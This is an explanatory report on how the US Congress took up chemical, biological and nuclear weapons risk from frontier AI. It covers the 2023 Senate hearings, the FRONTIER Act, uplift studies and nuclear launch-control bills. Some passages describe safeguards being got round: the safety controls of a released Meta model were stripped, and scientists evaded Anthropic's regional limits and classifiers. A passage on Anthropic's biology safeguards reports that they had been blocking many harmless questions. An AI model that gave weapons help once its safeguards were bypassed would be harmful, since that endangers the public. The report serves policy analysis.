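# How the US Congress took up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk in overseeing frontier AI

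## What Congress means by weapons risk from AI, and how it can act on it

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have argued that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models need federal oversight because they could help someone make or use weapons of mass destruction. They have made this argument in committee hearings, policy frameworks, stand-alone bills and parts of the yearly defense policy law, with sponsors from both parties. In July 2026, for example, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House, and the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published its text.

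Republicans and Democrats both say they take this danger seriously, but Congress has passed very little binding law in response, and no general federal law requires AI developers to address it. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (November 2026), a review of Congress's options on biosecurity, that no federal law set up broad regulatory authority over AI. It had reached the same finding in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025), which also noted that members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017 and that Congress had enacted fewer than 30 of them by May 2025.

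### Frontier models, CBRN and uplift

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which developers pretrain on large datasets and which people can then use for many tasks. Legislators need a more precise test so that companies can tell whether a rule applies to them. The most common test in law is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, by the think tank Third Way. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

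Developers can tell in advance whether a planned model will exceed a compute threshold. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and a model just under the threshold may be as capable in biology as one just over it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead has agencies identify "covered frontier models" through a classified test of their ability in cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

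CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual official grouping of weapons that can cause mass casualties. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which is scarce and guarded by governments, while the knowledge and equipment of biology are in ordinary research laboratories around the world. This helps explain why members of Congress worried about AI have talked so much about biology. CBRN does not include cyberattacks, but some bills mention them together. The FRONTIER Act, for example, refers to "a CBRN or cyber weapon."

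Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model, compared with what the person could do using other sources. A model that recites a page from a public textbook gives no uplift to anyone who could have opened the book. The proposed FRONTIER Act includes this comparison by counting only assistance "not otherwise publicly available."

Uplift is harder to measure than to define. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, describes an experiment that would measure it. Researchers would recruit reasonably talented people with no deep expertise, give them some time, money and basic equipment, and tell them to produce a weapon. All of them would have search engines and textbooks, but only half would have the AI model. If the half with the model succeeded reasonably often, and more often than the other half, the difference would be the uplift.

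Nobody can run that experiment, since it would mean making the weapon. Researchers can approximate it by setting laboratory tasks that involve similar difficulties but a harmless organism, or by having a human expert play the part of a future AI adviser over chat to find out where advice helps most. As of 2024, the most common method was to ask the model chemistry and biology questions, which was also the cheapest. A model that fails easy questions is probably a poor weapons adviser, but a high score does not show that a novice could get through the physical work with its help. The Congressional Research Service still raised a version of this doubt in November 2026, when models were far stronger than those the Carnegie Endowment had considered. It noted that someone has to synthesize and test a biological design that an AI model generates, and that the design may not work.

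### Three claims under one word

"Weapons risk" can mean that an AI model helps someone make a weapon, that the military puts AI into its own weapons and nuclear command systems, or that an AI system gets out of control. These meanings are easy to conflate. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, lists AI-accelerated production of biological weapons in the same sentence as accidental exchanges of fire set off by AI-enabled command systems. Both are reasonable national security concerns, but they pose almost entirely different problems for a legislator.

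The "weapons frame" here is the claim that AI needs oversight because it could help someone make or use CBRN weapons. In this frame, a person with bad intentions uses an AI model as a tool or adviser. Congress could act through private firms, by requiring AI companies to test their models and block dangerous requests, or by requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check what their customers order.

Military use of AI can be dangerous even if no terrorist or careless company is involved, and even if chatbots can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The fear is that officers will rely on an AI system in a crisis and it will be wrong, or that a machine will choose targets with nobody checking. Because the government is the user, a law would bind the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, in a dispute that became very public in 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,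 asked the Pentagon for a contract term ruling out their use in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough. In the autumn, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, urged members to write limits on military AI into the defense bill.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Such a scenario may involve weapons, but it doesn't have to. According to the Center for American Progress, the 2026 International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, and help with chemical, biological and radiological attacks as misuse.

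The FRONTIER Act also separates help with weapons from loss of control. Its term "catastrophic risk" covers a model that contributes materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a CBRN or cyber weapon, act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evade the control of its developer or user. Military use is not on the list, and the definition excludes lawful federal activity.

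Because of this distinction, a senator's vote to keep a human in charge of nuclear launches should not be counted as support for federal testing of commercial AI models. "Nuclear" is the term most likely to cause this mistake, because it is used both in CBRN and in the debate over launch authority.

### From a hearing to a law

Most of what Congress does about a new danger has no legal force. A committee or subcommittee holds a hearing, where witnesses testify and members question them. The hearing puts warnings on the public record and lets a chair claim the issue as their own. Some members then publish a framework, often as a letter to colleagues or to the White House, outlining what a law might contain before anyone has drafted one. The signers risk little, because a framework binds nobody and no one votes on it.

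A bill differs because it must specify who has to do what. After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. Most bills go no further, because the chair doesn't have to schedule them. If the chair takes one up, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members debate and vote on amendments, and then votes on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. AI fits this system badly because a bill about AI and weapons could go to the committees on commerce, homeland security, energy, foreign affairs or armed services, depending on its wording.

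In the House, a simple majority can pass a bill once the leadership brings it to the floor. The Senate is slower. Senators can pass an uncontroversial bill by unanimous consent, but if one objects, the leadership must usually win a cloture vote to limit debate, which takes three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 votes. Neither party has held 60 seats at any point since 2023, so in practice a contested bill needs senators from both. This is the most practical reason to look for an argument that appeals across party lines, but such an argument may not be enough, because two or three cosponsors from the other party make a bill bipartisan and still leave it well short of 60 votes.

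The House and Senate must then approve the same text before the bill goes to the president. If they have not done so when the two-year Congress ends, the bill expires and its sponsors have to start again. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and the 119th ends in January 2027.

### Why members aim for the defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. The fiscal 2025 act was the 64th in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act in December 2025. Reporters routinely call the NDAA "must-pass," as in Bloomberg Government's *Must-Pass Defense Policy Bill in Flux in Congress* (2025).

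The NDAA does not itself provide any money, which comes from separate appropriations bills. But many of the legal authorities in each NDAA, including some that govern bonuses for troops, expire after a year, and few members want to explain a vote against the armed forces. The final compromise also reaches each chamber as a single package that members cannot amend, so a senator who dislikes one provision has to accept it or vote against the whole bill.

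That makes the NDAA attractive to anyone with a stalled proposal. A companion *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service notes that many policymakers see it as a vehicle for other business. The fiscal 2025 act ran to 794 pages. In July 2026 the House allowed 320 floor amendments to its fiscal 2027 bill and arranged to send a voter eligibility measure to the Senate with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Nearly half of the fewer than 30 AI measures that Congress had enacted by May 2025 were provisions in defense authorization or appropriations laws. One was the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the Congressional Research Service considers arguably the most expansive federal AI law. It was part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which Congress enacted over a presidential veto.

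The annual defense bill is called "must-pass," but that is a prediction, and the votes can be close. The fiscal 2026 act passed the House by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The House passed its fiscal 2027 bill by only 216 to 212. On July 14, 2026, senators voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on their own version, but the motion needed 60 votes and failed. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's overall cost. Neither objection concerned AI, but a dispute over any part of a large bill can hold up every provision in it.

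Some provisions are also easier to add to the NDAA than others. The armed services committees write the bill, and a House member whose amendment falls under another committee's jurisdiction typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. An order to the Pentagon to study AI and biological weapons doesn't need this waiver, but a rule for commercial AI companies probably does, and a chair who opposes the rule can decline to grant it.

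### Duties on developers and duties on agencies

Two invented provisions show what is at stake in that difference.

- **A developer duty:** "A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations shall not release it until a federal laboratory has tested whether it gives uplift with biological weapons. The penalty is $1 million for each day of violation."
- **A government duty:** "Within 270 days, the Secretary of Energy shall send Congress a classified report on whether AI models could help a terrorist group obtain a nuclear weapon."

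The developer duty and the government duty both address weapons risk, and a member of Congress could describe either in a press release as action to stop AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. Only the developer duty changes what a company may do. It needs an agency with the power and staff to enforce it, and it gives a rich industry a reason to lobby. The government duty takes some officials a few months of work. It may still be worth having, since a good classified study could persuade members to go further.

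Actual bills often mix the two. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to undergo a yearly outside audit. It would also require the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on the organizations that do the checking. The AI laws already passed inside defense bills mainly direct the government itself. The 2020 act set up a White House office and an interagency committee, and another law, in the fiscal 2023 NDAA, told agencies to keep an inventory of their own uses of AI.

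A voluntary arrangement is weaker than either kind of duty. Executive Order 14409 provides for federal review of new frontier models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, but companies may decline. The Congressional Research Service points out that it is up to Congress whether to make testing compulsory.

### The weapons laws that members already knew

Congress had been legislating against weapons of mass destruction for decades before it took up AI, so an AI bill that mentioned pathogens and warheads fell into an existing category with its own committees, agencies and heroes. Political scientists who study "securitization," the process by which people come to accept an issue as a grave security threat, would expect that to matter.

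The favorite precedent is the Nunn-Lugar program. In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, proposed that the United States pay to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons before anyone could steal or sell them. The Senate approved the proposal 86 to 8, and the resulting law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing funds. The bipartisan measure passed quickly, as an amendment to another bill. It gave duties to the American government and did not require any American industry to change how it did business.

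Permanent federal offices dealt with the same threats. The Defense Department has the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which took over the Nunn-Lugar work. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the American nuclear stockpile and works to keep nuclear material from those who might misuse it. In 2018, Congress wrote the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office into law. A member drafting an AI bill could therefore assign a study or a test to officials who already held clearances and knew the subject.

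The Federal Select Agent Program comes closer to a duty on developers. It grew out of a 1996 law on transfers of dangerous pathogens, which Congress greatly strengthened in 2002 after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. Laboratories that hold any of the listed agents and toxins must register with the government, submit to inspection and keep out people who fail a federal security check. Violations carry penalties, and the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal biosafety or biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond this program. But the program controls only physical possession of the listed agents and toxins, so a company whose AI model can explain how to work with a listed pathogen has nothing to register if it keeps no pathogens itself.

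## The 2023 Senate hearings and the bioweapons warning

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law that within two or three years AI models might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Two computer scientists also testified: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

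All three witnesses wanted binding federal rules, but only Amodei based his argument mainly on biological risks. The senators also wanted rules, though mostly for other reasons.

### Amodei's argument

In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei started with the speed of AI progress. He proposed measuring an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates amount to about 6- to 20-fold growth a year, or about 180- to 8,000-fold over three years. He therefore argued that Congress should write rules for the models of 2025 or 2026.

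He then sorted the risks by how soon they might arise. Privacy, copyright, bias and misinformation were already problems, while highly autonomous systems that might threaten humanity were further off. He placed the misuse of AI in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and cyberattacks in between, two to three years away, and asked the senators to concentrate on that misuse, above all in biology.

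Amodei talked to Congress about biological weapons partly because he thought the danger was near and severe. He also gave the practical reason that long-term risks are abstract and distant, and so hard to address through policy, which means it may be best to work on more imminent risks that "serve as practice for them." This is an unusually frank explanation of why someone worried about loss of control might talk to Congress about biological weapons, but it doesn't show that he exaggerated the biological danger.

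Amodei based his warning on a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with outside biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise and knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook, and he told the senators that this helped protect the public. The researchers found that AI models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably." Amodei called this the first sign of risk.

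He did not tell the senators how many tasks the study included, report any scores, or compare people who had the model with people who did not. He had good reason to withhold details, since they might have helped an attacker, and he offered any senator a private briefing. Still, nobody outside those briefings could judge the study from the public record, which also did not show uplift.

Amodei reasoned that if the models of 2023 could fill in some of the missing pieces, and progress continued at the same pace, there was a "substantial risk" that the models of 2025 or 2026 would fill in all of them unless companies added safeguards. This extrapolation is weak because his growth figures measure what goes into training. Nobody can use them to work out when a model will master a given laboratory step, or whether a beginner could then perform it. Near the end of the hearing, he nevertheless said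 that for biological risk he would "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024."

Amodei asked Congress for three things:

- **Security for the AI supply chain,** from chipmaking equipment to the finished models on company servers, with strict cybersecurity standards for developers, including Anthropic.
- **Compulsory testing.** New models would have to pass safety tests during development and before release, and outside parties and government security experts would run some of them.
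- **Money for the science of measurement,** which he considered far behind the equivalent for cars and airplanes. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to oversee the work.

The testing proposal would have placed a demanding duty on developers. Amodei wrote that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome." The tests would cover weapons first, but he wanted the same system to be able to cover bias, misinformation, privacy and the capacity of AI systems to escape control. He presented weapons testing as a step toward general oversight of AI, telling Hawley that a government that began by testing for one danger could end up testing for many.

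The other two witnesses, Bengio and Russell, treated weapons as one of several concerns. Bengio asked for licenses, independent audits and heavy spending on defenses against "rogue" AI. Russell wanted a federal agency with the power to pull systems off the market for breaking rules, and his examples of violations ranged from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons.

### How the senators responded

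The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists five senators as present. Blumenthal was the only one who took up the bioweapons warning. In his opening statement he repeated the two-year timeline and suggested that it might be too long. Later he said that Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts for testing, while a company he did not name had used graduate students, and he asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei broadly agreed, but he wanted requirements that regulators could revise as they learned which tests worked.

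Blumenthal also changed the warning when he repeated it. Amodei's testimony on biology was about people misusing AI, but Blumenthal described a loss of control, in which an AI could "on its own" develop a pandemic virus or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply. The two risks need different tests, because testing whether a model gives good advice on pathogens does not show whether it will disobey its operators.

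Neither of the two Republicans present asked about biological weapons. Hawley named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, and he spent his first round of questions on Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least 10 percent of the company. On national security, he asked where AI chips came from and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. He then raised the low pay of Kenyan contractors who had screened violent material for OpenAI. At the end he asked each witness what Congress should do immediately, and Amodei gave his dates in response. Hawley also asked whether AI companies should pay people for the use of their personal data.

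Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and about musicians whose voices AI could imitate. Russell told her that the industry was not mature enough to regulate itself. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, focused on election fakes and on scammers who clone a grandchild's voice. Even Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election.

Blumenthal closed by praising the "bipartisan unanimity" in the room on the need for federal action. He had reason to, since he and Hawley had already introduced a bill to stop AI companies from using Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits. All four senators who spoke brought up the harm that social media had done while Congress failed to act. In July 2023, regret over that failure and Hawley's hostility to large technology companies did more to unite the parties than fear of a pandemic weapon.

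### Six hearings and a critique of them

The July session was the second of six that the subcommittee held under the title "Oversight of AI." The first was on May 16, 2023 (Gibson Dunn, *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation*), and its witnesses included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The third, in September 2023, dealt with legislation, the fourth with journalism and the fifth with election deepfakes. The last was on September 17, 2024. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists its witnesses, who included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff.

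In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings, covering 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of testimony, each one to six lines long, into themes. She concluded that senators repeated three ideas that came from the technology industry: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve American values. None of the three concerns weapons. Leach argues that these beliefs drew attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination and environmental damage.

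Senators sometimes dropped witnesses' caveats. Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the July hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses."

Leach's claim that industry dominated the witness list is harder to assess. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 participants. It labels eight of them only as technology industry, and including people with mixed or former industry ties brings the total to 13. Those 13 include Saunders and Gary Marcus, a professor and entrepreneur, who are both prominent critics of the leading AI companies.

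Leach's method also has limits. She is the sole author, reports no second coder, and illustrates each theme with quotations without counting how often it appears. She went looking for industry-led views of technology, so finding some is not surprising. She also sets aside lobbying and the funding of academic research, which may matter more than testimony. She argues that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI, but she leaves out Amodei, an industry witness at the same hearings who told Congress in writing that a substantial slowdown might be necessary.

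Her study bears on the bioweapons warning in one way, because the evidence for the warning came from a company that builds AI models and the senators could not check that evidence themselves.

### The licensing framework, the forums and the roadmap

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies developing advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. The framework would also let people harmed by AI sue.

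This was close to the testing system that Amodei had requested, but the framework did not justify it on the same grounds. It named harms including privacy violations, sexual deepfakes, election interference and dangers to children. Its national security section proposed export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI from China, Russia and other adversaries. The framework did not single out biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It was a general AI safety proposal and never became law. In 2025, the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

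The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, ran a separate effort with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. From September to December 2023 they held nine "AI Insight Forums," closed meetings where senators listened to executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Seven covered AI in general or subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The last two, both on December 6, covered catastrophic risk and national security, the subjects most relevant to weapons.

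Weapons had already come up at the first forum, in September 2023. According to *The Washington Post*, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said his group had cheaply removed the safety controls from a publicly released Meta model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find such information online. They disagreed about uplift, and neither had a controlled experiment to settle the question at the time.

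The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for the Senate's committees. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defense, and covered the workforce, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. They asked for money for the Defense, Homeland Security and Energy departments to assess and reduce CBRN threats that AI might worsen. They encouraged companies to test their models and asked committees to consider when testing should be compulsory, but they proposed no licensing agency. A month earlier, four other senators had sent them a framework that dealt almost entirely with weapons risk.

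The July 2023 warning had little effect on the two plans that followed. The licensing framework placed a strong duty on developers but did not frame it in terms of weapons risk. The roadmap mentioned weapons but assigned the work of addressing them to the government.

### The first uplift studies

Researchers published the first controlled comparisons in January 2024, six months after Amodei testified. At RAND, a policy research organization, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had teams play attackers planning a biological attack. Twelve teams of three people worked for seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours each. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans for viability and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only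 teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable, and the models sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI ran a larger test of its model GPT-4. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of 10. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance.

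The results of both studies fit Zuckerberg's reply better than Harris's warning. But the studies tested only written plans and answers, using models from 2023, while Amodei's forecast was about 2025 and 2026.

### Better models and a laboratory trial

By 2025 the leading companies had become less confident that their models were harmless. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models had, saying it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could meaningfully help with CBRN weapons. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies had decided not to wait for proof that their models could give such help.

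That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of what a beginner can do with AI help, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease as a stand-in. They received safety training but no protocols or teaching. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

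The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). These figures show no sign of uplift, but too few people finished to conclude much from this result alone. The statistical range for AI's effect runs from a 76 percent fall in the success rate to a rise of more than two and a half times.

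Other results suggested that AI helped modestly. Hong and colleagues found that 69 percent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and that the AI group did so about six days sooner. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

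AI appears to help novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In another 2026 experiment, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Models working alone did better still, which suggests that inexperienced users fail to get much of the information the models can provide. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts the novices' results with the weaker evidence from physical laboratories. It also cites work in which frontier models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

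People who already know biology may get more out of AI because they can ask sharper questions and spot wrong answers. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates who had AI help scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review by AI researchers, called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. It cited a recent study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon, as well as earlier studies that had found little or no effect.

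Amodei's forecast was partly right. AI models acquired a great deal of expert biological knowledge within the two to three years he predicted. But in a mid-2025 trial, two years after he spoke, they did not supply all the missing pieces for beginners in a laboratory, even with safety classifiers off. The trial cannot show whether he was right about the third year, because the models of late 2026 are far stronger. The absence of an attack does not refute him either, because he was describing what might happen without safeguards, and companies added them.

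Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes that uplift should count as material only in scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. Comparing a model with other public tools also has a weakness, since a model can pass because other dangerous tools already exist. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of novices planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, in which the AI company compared its new model Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The result was not statistically significant, though Reflection used it as one input in judging the added risk of releasing Beam. It is reasonable to ask what one more model adds, but if every developer compares its model with the last one released, the danger can grow a little each time without any developer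 exceeding a risk threshold. The FRONTIER Act's test of public availability might have the same problem.

### Working scientists and Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research with possible military value. The scientists were in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude and got around the company's regional restrictions, and some concealed the purpose of their work. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and did not assert that any of them intended harm.

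In the first case, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research involved making a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a private service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The service's developer later used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days.

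Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers guarded the stronger models, so this person used two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that they gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. In a third case, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the proposal focused on weakening a virus. They also let through most of the work in the last two cases, which involved venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or poisons.

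Anthropic says that its classifiers worked in the areas they were built to cover, and that the cases do not show an imminent biological threat. In a 30-day review of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic is judging its own product, much as it was in 2023, but this time it published far more detail.

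The cases also differ from the danger Amodei described to the Senate. He warned that AI would enable more people to make a biological weapon, and Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep novices from obtaining known weapons. The scientists in the 2026 cases already had training, laboratories and sometimes state support. The pre-release testing he had asked to be required of developers would do little to stop someone who hides their identity and purpose. Anthropic now argues that companies should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have verified.

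Blocking too much also causes problems. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had cut by about 85 percent the number of biology questions that its model Claude Fable 5 handed over to a weaker one. Many had been harmless questions about health or schoolwork. Anthropic made that change on its own authority, just as it had chosen to add the safeguards. After the September cases became public, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, complained that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," according to the news site Common Dreams.

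## Human control of nuclear launch decisions

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* on April 26, 2023, three months before Amodei testified about biological weapons. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, cosponsored the bill. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version on May 1.

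The bill concerned the military's own use of AI, not what a commercial model may tell a user about making a weapon.

### The 2023 bill

The House bill's binding provision would have barred federal spending, in any fiscal year, on using an autonomous weapons system "not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The bill defined an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, a definition taken from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. It defined "meaningful human control" as human control over which targets the system selects and engages, and over when, where and how it is used.

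The bill also stated, as a nonbinding "sense of Congress," that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. This statement was broader than the spending ban, which applied only to autonomous weapons systems.

Congress often restrains the military by refusing to fund something, but that method was poorly suited to this case. The ban covered using a system to launch a weapon or pick its targets, so the Pentagon could arguably have built and installed an automatic launch system without breaking the rule until it switched the system on, when a spending restriction would offer little protection.

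Lieu's next attempt avoided this problem. In June 2023 he offered an amendment to the House's fiscal 2024 defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10*, requiring the Secretary of Defense to ensure meaningful human control over the launch of any nuclear weapon. This rule governs how the military designs its command system, so inspectors could check compliance in peacetime. The June text defined meaningful human control as his earlier bill did, but Lieu dropped the definition in his July 10 revision. In September he proposed a one-sentence spending ban, also without a definition, as an amendment to the defense appropriations bill. Fox News reported in July 2023 that Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed making the Pentagon follow the State Department's guidance on military AI.

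The bill had bipartisan support only in the House, where it had 20 Democratic and 5 Republican cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Markey's cosponsors in the Senate were Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. LegiScan, another bill tracker, still listed the House bill as in committee in November 2024. It expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

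### What Congress enacted in 2024

In December 2024, Congress put a weaker version of the idea into law as section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. According to the section, AI could help protect strategic communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient and model how stockpiled weapons behave. The section also calls for "particular care" that these tools do not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

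The next part, on human control, declares it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," and lists three ways it could do so. AI could affect how the weapons function. It could interfere with the validation of messages from command authorities, which is how a launch crew confirms that an order is genuine. Or it could weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

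Section 1638 is law, but it only states a policy. It does not cut off funding, set a deadline, require a report or make any official responsible for compliance. An administration that ignored it would have to explain itself to the armed services committees, which creates some pressure to comply, but there seems to be nothing in it that a court could enforce.

| | The 2023 bill | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|
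| Legal force | Ban on federal spending | Statement of policy |
| Technology | Autonomous weapons systems | AI in general |
| Launch | No launch by a system outside meaningful human control | Humans must act to carry out the president's decision |
| Choice of targets | Same ban as for launch | No rule |
| Meaning of human control | Control of targets, time, location and manner of use | No definition |
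| Checks on launch orders | No rule | AI should not compromise them |
| Early warning | No rule | Favors AI, with care |

Section 1638 is weaker than the 2023 bill in most respects, but it covers more technology and protects the checks on launch orders. An AI system that forged or wrongly approved a launch order could be as dangerous as one that fired a missile, but the bill's ban might not have covered that system if it was not itself a weapon.

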